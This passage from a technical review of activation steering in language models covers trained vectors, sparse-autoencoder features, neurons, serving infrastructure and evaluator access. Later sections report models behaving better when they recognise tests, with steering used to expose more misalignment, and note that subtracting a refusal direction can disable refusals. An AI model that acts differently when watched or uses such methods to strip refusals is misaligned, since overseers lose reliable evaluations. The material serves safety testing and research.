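Training also needs examples of the wanted responses. For each concept in *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues used 72 responses from GPT-4o mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. At the price they report, these 144 examples cost less than a cent. Because another model writes the target responses, researchers can train a vector towards behaviour that no prompt produces in the steered model.

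### ReFT-r1: one direction for reading and writing

Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both found that the directions that best detect a concept may steer poorly. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *AXBENCH*, trains a single direction $w$ to do both jobs. It first scores each token by how far its activation points along $w$, and counts negative values as zero:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w)$$

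During training, the method adds $w$ to every activation at a strength equal to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text. If four tokens score 4, 2, 1 and 0, and $k$ is 2, the strength is 3. As before, the training objective rewards a high probability for the wanted response. It also includes a penalty proportional to the scores outside the top $k$, here 1 and 0. The penalty pushes $w$ towards a direction that scores high on a few tokens and close to zero on the rest.

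Training ReFT-r1 requires example responses and gradients. After training, the operator steers with the usual formula $h + \alpha w$ and can also use $w$ to measure how strongly a text contains the concept. In tests on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. The supervised steering vector did not, so fitting a vector by gradient descent does not guarantee a strong effect.

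### RePS: learning from pairs of responses

Training can raise the probability of a wanted response and still leave it less likely than the model's normal response. Preference training compares the two directly, so it needs pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, built on an earlier method of this kind, BiPO, which Cao and colleagues published in 2024. BiPO measures how much steering changes the probability of each response relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model fairly close to the original. Wu and colleagues suspected that this prevents drastic changes. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is extremely unlikely without steering. Their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering or RePS,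 drops this anchor. Writing $y^c$ for the response with the concept, $y$ for the ordinary one and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, it tries to increase

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|} \log P_v(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|} \log P_v(y \mid x)$$

where $P_v$ is the probability with steering. The weight $\beta$ is the gap between the two log probabilities in the unsteered model, $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y^c \mid x)$, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. If the ordinary response has a log probability of −20 and the one with the concept −50, $\beta$ is 30. Training then puts most of its effort into making the unlikely response likelier. The unsteered model still determines this weight, but nothing in the objective ties the steered model to it.

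The other half of the objective reverses the preference. The researchers remove $v$ by directional ablation instead of adding it, but only where an activation has a positive component along $v$, and they train the vector so that the model then prefers the ordinary response. The same vector therefore learns to produce a concept when added and to suppress it when removed. The researchers also vary the steering strength at random during training, which they found made training much more stable.

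With 72 pairs per concept, RePS was better at introducing concepts than both BiPO and the plain objective on four instruction-trained models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion. It came closer to the performance of prompting but did not match it.

### Are trained vectors better than the difference of means?

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, thinks vectors found by gradient descent are plainly better at steering while maintaining the quality of the text, and that they cause less crosstalk, meaning unwanted effects on other behaviour. In Hewitt's view, the difference of means doesn't work particularly well by comparison. Hewitt cites the BiPO and RePS papers and a companion study, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*.

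There is good reason to expect this, because $h + \alpha v$ can only do as well as the best available $v$, and training searches for that vector by its effect on the output. Training can also include a penalty for side effects, whereas computing a difference of means has no step where one could be added. Hewitt's vectors, for example, come from an objective that rewards the wanted responses and penalises departures from the original probabilities.

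If Hewitt is right, many disappointing steering results come from a poor method of choosing $v$ rather than from the limits of adding a vector. This matters when comparing steering with prompting, because the steering method tested is so often the difference of means.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The RePS paper mainly compares training objectives with one another, and it describes BiPO as scaling poorly to large models. *AXBENCH* compares trained vectors with the difference of means on the same data, but it averages activations over full responses, without the instruction that called for the concept. Ye and colleagues later tested six sources of activations and found that a similar one was the weakest. With a better source, the difference of means might have come closer to ReFT-r1's performance.

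### Raising or clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

All the methods so far begin with a behaviour that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, begins with a large collection of activations and no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a long list of directions $d_j$, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \Big\| h - \sum_j a_j\, d_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

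The number $a_j$ is the feature's activity at that token. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most of the activities at or near zero. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

Someone still has to find the right feature. Usually a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description, and researchers search the descriptions. They then check whether the feature is also active in unrelated passages, and whether changing it has the expected effect on the output. To steer, they can add $\alpha d_j$ at every token, as with any other vector. Or they can clamp the feature, which means holding its activity at a fixed value $c$:

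$$h \leftarrow h + (c - a_j)\, d_j$$

If the feature's activity is 2 at one token and 0 at the next, clamping it to 10 adds $8d_j$ at the first token and $10d_j$ at the second. Steering by addition would add the same multiple of $d_j$ at both tokens, regardless of the feature's existing activity.

In a famous example from May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and reported the work in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a summary in the LessWrong discussion *i am the golden gate bridge*, such features respond to the same subject across languages and in both text and images, and this one was close to features for other things in San Francisco and California. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest observed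 activity, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

The demonstration showed that steering with a feature could work on a large commercial model. It didn't establish how often a feature with a suitable description would steer well, and later results were less encouraging. On the *AXBENCH* concepts, SAE features did worse than the difference of means at both detecting and steering. Wu and colleagues took those concepts from the SAE features' own descriptions, which may have favored the SAEs. But a feature with a wrong description fails the test, while the other methods learn the described concept from examples. To reduce the effect of wrong descriptions, Wu and colleagues also selected the SAE feature that best separated the training examples.

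Descriptions of features usually come from the text that activates them, but steering depends on what a feature does to later layers. Steering with a feature that detects insults may not make the model insulting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. If this holds, it would be better to search for steering vectors by effect as well as by description.

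### Using a single neuron

A model also has directions that nobody needs to train. The part of each layer that follows attention, called an MLP, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by that number:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n$$

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context turns on and off. To steer with it, an operator adds the neuron's vector $w_n$, scaled by $\alpha$, whatever the context. Radford and colleagues controlled sentiment with one unit in 2017, but researchers later lost interest in neurons because many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were largely an attempt to get around this problem.

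Shone, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, returned to neurons in November 2026. They had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what its output vector contributes. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. "Trained" here includes tools that need labelled examples or a learned dictionary of features, so the result doesn't mean that a neuron matches the best gradient-trained vector. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

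A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), explains why this might work. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it contributed the name "John" in both cases. This neuron's effective activations are negative, so it contributes $-w_n$, and adding $+w_n$ would push the model away from "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the choice of layer may matter less for these vectors.

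*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons have a single dominant role, and they have most of their influence when their activations are extreme. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the studied neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. These results are about understanding neurons, and a neuron with predictable activity may still be too weak to steer the model.

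The website *Neuron Persona Library* gives an idea of how many neurons have a dramatic effect. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (just under 4%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one layer 7 neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The added vector started at 1.25 times the typical length of the activation, and the makers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. A push that large can make a model answer strangely without revealing what the neuron does in ordinary text. The test also covers only one question, and about a third of replies under strong pushes changed when the same prompt ran in a different batch.

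### What a working vector shows about the model

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that making a model more formal with a vector does not show that the vector is the model's own representation of formality, because many other vectors would have had the same effect. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the observations could have come from only one value of it. A steering vector would be identifiable if no vector pointing in a different direction gave the same outputs for every prompt and strength.

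Their proof makes three mild assumptions: the layers above respond smoothly to small changes, the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and steering has some effect on the output. It also makes a stronger one, that the output changes in proportion to the steering. If $o$ is the list of scores the model gives to all possible next tokens, then

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where $o_0$ is the list without steering and the matrix $J$ records how much each score changes with each entry of the activation. Now take any vector $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$. Since $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same scores as steering with $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do equally well, so if one such vector exists, there are infinitely many alternatives to $v$.

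The example with "Hello" and "Hey" has the same ambiguity. The odds between the two words depend only on the first entry of $v$ minus the second, so (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, −2) all have the same effect, and nobody could tell from the output which of them was "the" direction for "Hello".

A full language model has far more possible tokens than entries in an activation, so there may be no $v_0$ with exactly no effect. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and $v_0$ would have to have no effect for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions have very little effect. They tested this on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion). They built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, added random directions at right angles to them, and scored the outputs with classifiers. The extra direction changed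 the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

This shows that the trait scores barely changed, but the outputs could still have differed. When Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the token scores directly on Qwen, the truthfulness vector moved them by 113 units, and adding a random direction of equal length moved them by another 118, so the added direction did have an effect. They point out that it shifted Qwen's scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But this ratio would be about 0.71 even if every direction mattered equally, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart. The ratios for Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that some directions matter less than others.

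Another of their results fits the theory badly. On Llama, the sentiment vectors from the difference of means and from principal component analysis pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the outputs scored about the same. If only the part of the second vector that lies along the first mattered, the second should have pushed sentiment the other way. Perhaps the rest of the second vector also affected sentiment, or perhaps neither vector changed the scores much.

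These problems don't refute the logical point that a test that scores only formality can't distinguish between vectors that produce formality equally well. Steering needs a vector that has the right effect on later layers, and many vectors can have that effect, including some with large components that the model never uses for formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that the limitation concerns what vectors represent and that steering still works.

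Evidence that the model itself represents formality along $v$ has to come from how it behaves without the added vector. One can check whether ordinary formal text moves the activations along $v$, and whether ablating $v$ makes the model less formal. A difference of means passes the first check almost by construction, at least on the texts that produced it, and a neuron's vector is something the model itself adds to the residual stream. Neither property is guaranteed for a gradient-trained vector. Hewitt sees no reason to call the other kinds of vector more natural, and average activations are indeed odd objects. But Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four strengths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a direction stands for one concept.

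The ambiguity matters in practice when an operator uses a vector outside the conditions in which it was tested. Two vectors with equal formality scores may affect accuracy differently, or behave differently on other prompts and at higher strengths, so each needs its own tests for side effects.

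## What access steering requires and who has it

Making a steering vector and using it require different kinds of access. Computing one as a difference of means takes only the ability to read activations, while training one requires gradients. To use either kind, the operator must be able to change activations while the model generates text.

| Source of the vector | Access needed to make it | Access needed to use it |
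|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Read activations | Change activations |
| Gradient descent | Add a trial vector and compute gradients through the later layers | Change activations |
| SAE feature | Read a very large number of activations, or download an SAE that someone else trained | Change activations, and also read them if clamping the feature |
| Single neuron | Read the weights | Change activations |

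Training an SAE also uses gradients, but they pass only through the SAE, so a saved collection of activations is enough.

One person can make a steering vector and another can apply it. EasySteer, a software framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), comes with ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use, including safety, sentiment and writing style. It can also fetch SAE features from the website Neuronpedia. Someone who downloads one of these vectors may never need to read the model's activations, but must still be able to change them.

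Users of a text-only interface can't see the model's activations or set their values. They send text, the provider's computers calculate the activations, and the users get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Some methods try to get an effect similar to steering using only text or output probabilities.

### Moving a vector to another model

A vector built on an open-weight model could not simply be added to a closed model's activations, even if the closed model's provider accepted vectors from customers. The vector must have the same number of entries as the activation, and that number can differ even between models in the same family. An activation has 2,304 entries in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

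Even when two models' activations have the same length, a steering vector from one may not work in the other. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have activations with 4,096 entries, so adding a vector from one to the other would cause no error, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the right behaviour. Training doesn't determine which entries stand for what. If a model's activations had two entries, we could swap them everywhere and rearrange the weights to match. The new model would write exactly the same text, but the steering vector (3, −1) would have to become (−1, 3). Models from different companies, trained on different data, differ by much more than a swap and may not represent the same concepts.

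A steering vector is more likely to work on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was built for than on an unrelated model. The copy starts from the same weights and may keep much of the same internal arrangement, though the operator still has to test this. If the vector doesn't transfer, someone has to build a new one for each model or learn a translation between the two models' activations, which requires access to both.

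### Steering with a hook

On a small open-weight model, the engineering is easy. Researchers usually run such models in PyTorch, a programming library that lets them attach a hook to any part of a network. A hook is a function that runs whenever that part finishes its calculation, and it can replace the result. In simplified code:

```
v = load("formality_vector")
alpha = 5

def steer(layer, inputs, output):
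    return output + alpha * v

hook = model.layers[14].register_forward_hook(steer)
model.generate("How do I return a parcel?")
hook.remove()
```

PyTorch calls `steer` each time layer 14 produces activations, and the next layer receives the altered values. The last line restores the model's normal behavior. A function that only reads activations would save `output` and return it unchanged. Computing gradients takes a few more lines and considerably more memory, because the software must store intermediate results for the backward pass.

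### Steering one user among many

A company with thousands of users can't afford to run a model this way. It uses an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, one of the most popular, to get as many tokens per second as possible out of each graphics processor (GPU). Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that such engines leave out features researchers rely on during development, because this makes the model cheaper to run. Standard vLLM provides no way to read or change activations. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the extension points in vLLM and SGLang, a similar engine, give access only to the final scores for the next token.

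Batching is part of the difficulty. The engine processes many users' requests at once and stacks their activations as the rows of one table. Requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish, so a row that belongs to one customer now may belong to another a moment later. The hook above would add the formality vector to every row, including those from other users' requests. To steer only one request, the software must track which request and token each row belongs to.

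The other difficulty comes from how engines save time. A GPU runs a long series of small operations, which the computer's main processor normally issues one by one. *Foundry* (2026) explains that when a model generates text, each operation is so short that issuing them can take a significant part of the total time. Engines therefore record the whole series once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command for each new token. *CoRun* (2026) points out that a replay needs the same operations and the same memory addresses as the recording. If a batch has 31 tokens and the nearest recording is for 32, the engine adds a dummy token, because the wasted work often takes less time than issuing the operations separately.

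A replay repeats the recorded GPU operations without running the program code that first issued them, so a hook attached after the recording does nothing. The addition made by a hook attached earlier becomes part of the recording and applies to everyone. The operator can turn the recordings off, but this slows the model for all users. A better solution is to record an addition that reads its vectors from a fixed place in memory. Before each token, the engine fills that place with the right vector for each row, or zeros for users who didn't ask for steering.

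Ko and colleagues released version 1 of their vLLM plug-in, an IBM project, in November 2026. By default, the plug-in builds the steering operation into the CUDA graphs. The operator sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file, and individual requests can override these settings. Ko and colleagues call the slowdown small but report no speeds, and they warn that intervening in too many places can make an engine much less usable.

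EasySteer has measured speeds. It wraps each layer when vLLM loads the model and applies the vector to the layer's output. It also keeps track of tokens and of whether the model is reading the prompt or writing the answer, so an operator can steer only at chosen points. Xu and colleagues timed it on one GPU with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors made entirely of zeros, so that the text stayed the same and only the speed could change. Without steering, vLLM produced about 7,560 tokens per second when it handled many requests with long answers, and 68 when it handled a single request. Steering reduced the speed by these amounts:

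| Steering | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4.2% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| All 28 layers | 6.5% | 12.3% | 16.2% | 21.3% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 9.4% | 18.9% | 23.0% | 34.4% |

For a busy service with one vector at one layer and long answers, a loss of about 4% is easy to accept. Xu and colleagues also call the overhead for single requests modest, but a loss of a third is more than modest. The percentages might be lower on a larger model, where each layer takes longer and a fixed delay matters less, but this test doesn't show that.

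When generating many long answers at once with steering at all layers, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, both older steering libraries. Most of this advantage seems to come from vLLM's handling of batches, because with a single long answer EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

Steering is harder to implement on very large models because inference engines often split each layer across several GPUs, so the whole activation may not be on any single GPU. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that popular open-source steering libraries do not yet handle large models split this way. Along with the price of hardware, this is one reason so much steering research uses models small enough for one GPU.

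### What steering and prompting cost to run

People often recommend steering as a way to save computation, since a vector adds no text for the model to process. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) questions how much it saves by comparing the computation needed for a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens with that needed for a vector. The comparison is useful, but the figures in the paper's text and table contradict each other, and neither set follows from its formula.

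A prompt costs extra computation because the model looks back at the prompt's tokens whenever it writes a new one. For each token, attention stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, with $d_k$ and $d_v$ entries. If the prompt has $x$ tokens, the whole context has $C$, and an activation has $H$ entries, Wu's formula for the extra share of computation is

$$\frac{x\,(2d_k + d_v)}{C\,(2d_k + d_v) + 4H^2}$$

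Wu sets $H$ to 4,096 and both $d_k$ and $d_v$ to 64, as an example of a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, this gives

$$\frac{50 \times 192}{16{,}384 \times 192 + 4 \times 4{,}096^2} = \frac{9{,}600}{70{,}254{,}592} \approx 0.00014 = 0.014\%$$

The three versions of the result are:

| Prompt length, in a 16,384-token context | Wu's text | Wu's table | Wu's formula, recalculated |
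|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0001% | 0.008% | 0.014% |
| 400 tokens | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.11% |

The figures in the text look like fractions that Wu forgot to multiply by 100. The table also wrongly shows the overhead of a 400-token prompt falling from 1.56% in a 512-token context to 0.06% in a 16,384-token one. The formula gives about 0.11% for both, because the term $4H^2$ is much larger than the other terms.

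The inputs need correcting too. A key with 64 entries belongs to a single attention head, and a layer has many heads. In a typical model with $H$ = 4,096, the keys for all heads in a layer total 4,096 entries, and so do the values. With these sizes, the formula gives 0.23% for the 50-token prompt and 1.8% for the 400-token one. The formula also omits the MLP, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the $4H^2$ term covers. Including it lowers the results to about 0.15% and 1.2%. These percentages are still small, but they are about a thousand times those in Wu's text.

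Memory matters more than computation. The engine has to keep the keys and values for the whole context, and a prompt of $x$ tokens in a context of $C$ tokens takes up $x/C$ of that memory. In a 4,096-token context, a 50-token prompt takes up 1.2% and a 400-token prompt 9.8%. In a 16,384-token context, the shares are 0.3% and 2.4%. Wu concludes that both computation and memory are below 0.06% for contexts over 4,096 tokens, which is far too low for memory. An engine can reduce the actual memory use by storing a prompt once for all the conversations that begin with it.

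Wu's figures for the vector are consistent with the formulas. One vector uses about 0.02% as much memory as the keys and values of a 4,096-token context, and adding it increases computation by about 0.0002%. The memory share is lower if the calculation counts all the attention heads.

In theory, then, a vector adds hundreds or thousands of times less overhead than a prompt. In practice, Xu and colleagues measured a slowdown of at least 4%, far more than the addition itself can explain, so nearly all of it must come from the surrounding software. For a short instruction, the difference in overhead gives an operator little reason to prefer either method. But a vector that has the same effect as a prompt of several thousand tokens could save a good deal of memory. Even after these corrections, Wu is still right on the broader point that the extra engineering steering requires has to be justified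 by its effect on the model's behaviour.

### Who can steer which models

Anyone with suitable hardware can read, train on and change the activations of an open-weight model. With a closed model, usually only the developer can. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes text as the only control most users have. Golden Gate Claude was a partial exception because users could talk to a steered model, but Anthropic had chosen the feature and its strength.

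Offering steering to customers is technically easier than it was in 2023. Ko and colleagues' plug-in works with vLLM's server and accepts different settings for each request, so a company that hosts an open-weight model could let customers send a vector and a strength with their text. The company could also offer a fixed set of controls, such as a slider for formality, which would save customers from building vectors and keep the activations hidden. Developers of closed models should be able to add something similar to their own systems, so access to steering there depends mainly on whether they want to allow it.

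### Steering in safety tests

Developers can use steering for a testing problem that prompting handles badly. Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A tester could write "this is not a test" in the prompt, but the model may still treat the prompt as a test, and the sentence would be out of place in a real request. With white-box access, a tester can look for a direction in the model's activations that separates obvious tests from realistic situations, and steer against it without changing the text.

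Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported the results in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests at release. According to Mishra and colleagues, the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, and the misalignment rate was 8% in one trial with one vector.

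The 8% comes from one vector, so it does not estimate how often Claude misbehaves in real use. A vector can also cause bad behaviour by damaging the model in some general way. Testers can check for this by comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same length and by confirming that the steered answers are still coherent. Even so, the increase suggests that near-perfect scores on the standard tests may have depended partly on the model recognising them. Testers with only the text interface could have repeated those tests many times without discovering this.

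### What outside evaluators can reach

Apart from the developers, outside evaluators have the strongest reason to want this method. In early 2026, the nonprofit METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It reveals much more than the answer alone, but it is still output and does not give evaluators access to the model's activations.

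In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving broader, "employee-like access". Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" With Employee-Level Access* that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has used steering in its own safety tests, so these tools could well include it, but the general promise of employee-like access doesn't confirm that they do.

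OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length, and only Goodfire's clearly cover activations.

| Evaluator | Developer | Access described | Model internals |
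|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk teams | Possible |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability researchers on site, using Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, tools and computing power | Not listed |
| METR | OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of one large training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Not listed |
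| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, some internal evaluations and transcripts | Not listed |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. An evaluator can steer a checkpoint if they can load it into software of their choice, but not if they can only sample from it (generate text). OpenAI's terms for METR refer to sampling. Its terms for Apollo are less specific, and the accompanying tools might allow more than sampling.

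A team of six from Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or over later models, and whether reasoning about this would be detectable. Models' awareness of being tested is directly relevant to these questions, and Apollo has already studied with OpenAI how that awareness changes their behaviour. Steering could therefore be especially useful to this team.

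Transluce has six weeks for its pilot with OpenAI, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the report may show whether those requests included activations.

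Goodfire, the one evaluator at OpenAI with explicit access to model internals, will monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He welcomes the programme as a whole but doesn't think it meets Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers take a similar view.

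### Should auditors have white-box access?

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more access. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and tells auditors more about why it fails. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a developer built and deployed the model. Che and colleagues later added that a black-box test gives only a lower bound on how often a model can misbehave. If an auditor's prompts make a model misbehave in 2% of attempts, other inputs might do so far more often, and the auditor has no way to know. In their tests, interventions on activations and weights exposed failures more reliably.

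Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests on a finished model are inadequate. Models can do harm inside the company before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise when they are being tested. Steering helps only with the third problem. An auditor who could see every activation but didn't know how the company monitors its agents would still miss much of the risk.

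Mishra and colleagues urge caution in interpreting white-box tests because, they argue, a harmful behaviour produced by steering need not be one that a user could produce by typing. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so they can produce only finitely many activations. Adding a vector almost certainly moves an activation to a point that no prompt can reach. The researchers proved this for difference-of-means vectors under fairly mild assumptions, and their searches on three open-weight models found no prompts that reproduced the steered activations.

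The warning is fair, but the theorem is about exact equality between activations. A prompt might produce activations that differ slightly from the steered ones and still lead to the same harmful text. Tests like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also meant to show how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real, rather than what a hostile user could type. For that purpose, the steered state has to resemble the natural one closely enough for the behaviour to carry over. Whether it does is an empirical question that neither the theorem nor a single steering result can settle.

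Developers have several reasons to keep activations private. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out details that could speed up competitors. Anthropic also reserves the right to redact information about its models' architecture. Activations reveal some of this information, because the number of entries in an activation vector is the model's width.

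A customer who could read the activations for a provider's hidden instructions might also be able to recover the instructions by trying candidate tokens until the activations matched. Mishra and colleagues build on a proof that different prompts almost always produce different activations, which makes it possible to work back from the activations to the prompt.

Permission to change activations is the more dangerous kind. Refusal often depends largely on one direction in the activations, so anyone who can subtract a vector of their choice may be able to turn refusal off. A provider could allow only vectors it had approved, but customers would then lose much of the flexibility that makes steering attractive.

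These are good reasons not to offer unrestricted steering to the public, but much weaker reasons to refuse it to evaluators who work on the developer's premises and computers under confidentiality agreements. The weights can stay on site, and the developer can still review what the evaluators publish. The remaining drawbacks are staff time, engineering work and the risk that a few more people learn how the model is built.

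## Four views on when steering is worth its access requirement

Researchers disagree on whether steering is useful enough to justify requiring access to a model's activations, even when they agree on how it works. Some think it provides control that prompting can't, and others think prompting is better in nearly every case. A third group treats the two methods as versions of the same thing, and a fourth sees steering mainly as a tool for studying and testing models. Some researchers have argued for more than one of these overlapping views.

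### Steering as a separate form of control

The original argument for steering is that models have abilities that people don't know how to prompt for. Turner and colleagues point out that models do much better on many tests when told to think step by step. This instruction adds no information about the problem, so the model must already have had the ability. They call the gap between what a model can do and what people can get it to do an "elicitation overhang", and they hoped steering would narrow it more reliably than prompting.

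They also suspect that a model may be capable of some behaviour that no prompt can produce. For example, a model might learn to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians from text that never combines eloquence with mathematics. It may contain everything needed to write eloquent mathematics, but if it imitates its training text accurately, it will assign such writing a very low probability, and "there may exist no prompt" that produces it. Steering might activate the eloquence and the mathematics together.

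This example fits a model that only imitates its training text. Developers now also train models to follow instructions, so a user can ask for eloquent mathematics. The argument therefore has to rest on behaviour that developers missed or deliberately suppressed in this training. The LessWrong post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* considers a harder case, a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could understand an instruction and still not follow it, so instructions may not be enough to control it. A vector acts directly on the activations and does not depend on the model following instructions, though someone still has to find a vector that works.

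Ostermann and colleagues take a broader view, in which adapting a model means reliably changing its behaviour to meet new requirements, whether through its weights, its input or its activations. They consider the activations a natural place to intervene because the weights set out which behaviours are possible, but the activations "determine which behaviors are actually realized". They recommend changing the weights when a change should be permanent and apply everywhere, and prompting for quick, exploratory work on a particular task. They recommend steering when a change should be temporary or depend on the context, and should leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

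They also rate each method on eight criteria, based on earlier studies. The ratings for prompting and for difference-of-means steering are:

| Criterion | Prompting | Difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mixed | Good |
| Generalisation to new settings | Mixed | Mixed |
| Specificity | Mixed | Good |
| Computing efficiency | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | Good | Good |
| Combining several changes | Good | Mixed |
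| Ease of use | Good | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Good | Good |

Steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning and takes fewer resources, which supporters often praise, but a prompt is just as easy to remove. In the ratings, steering beats prompting only on reliability and specificity, and it does worse at combining changes, which the example of eloquent mathematics requires. Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They also warn that steering guarantees neither safety nor long-term stability, and that it might interfere with safety training.

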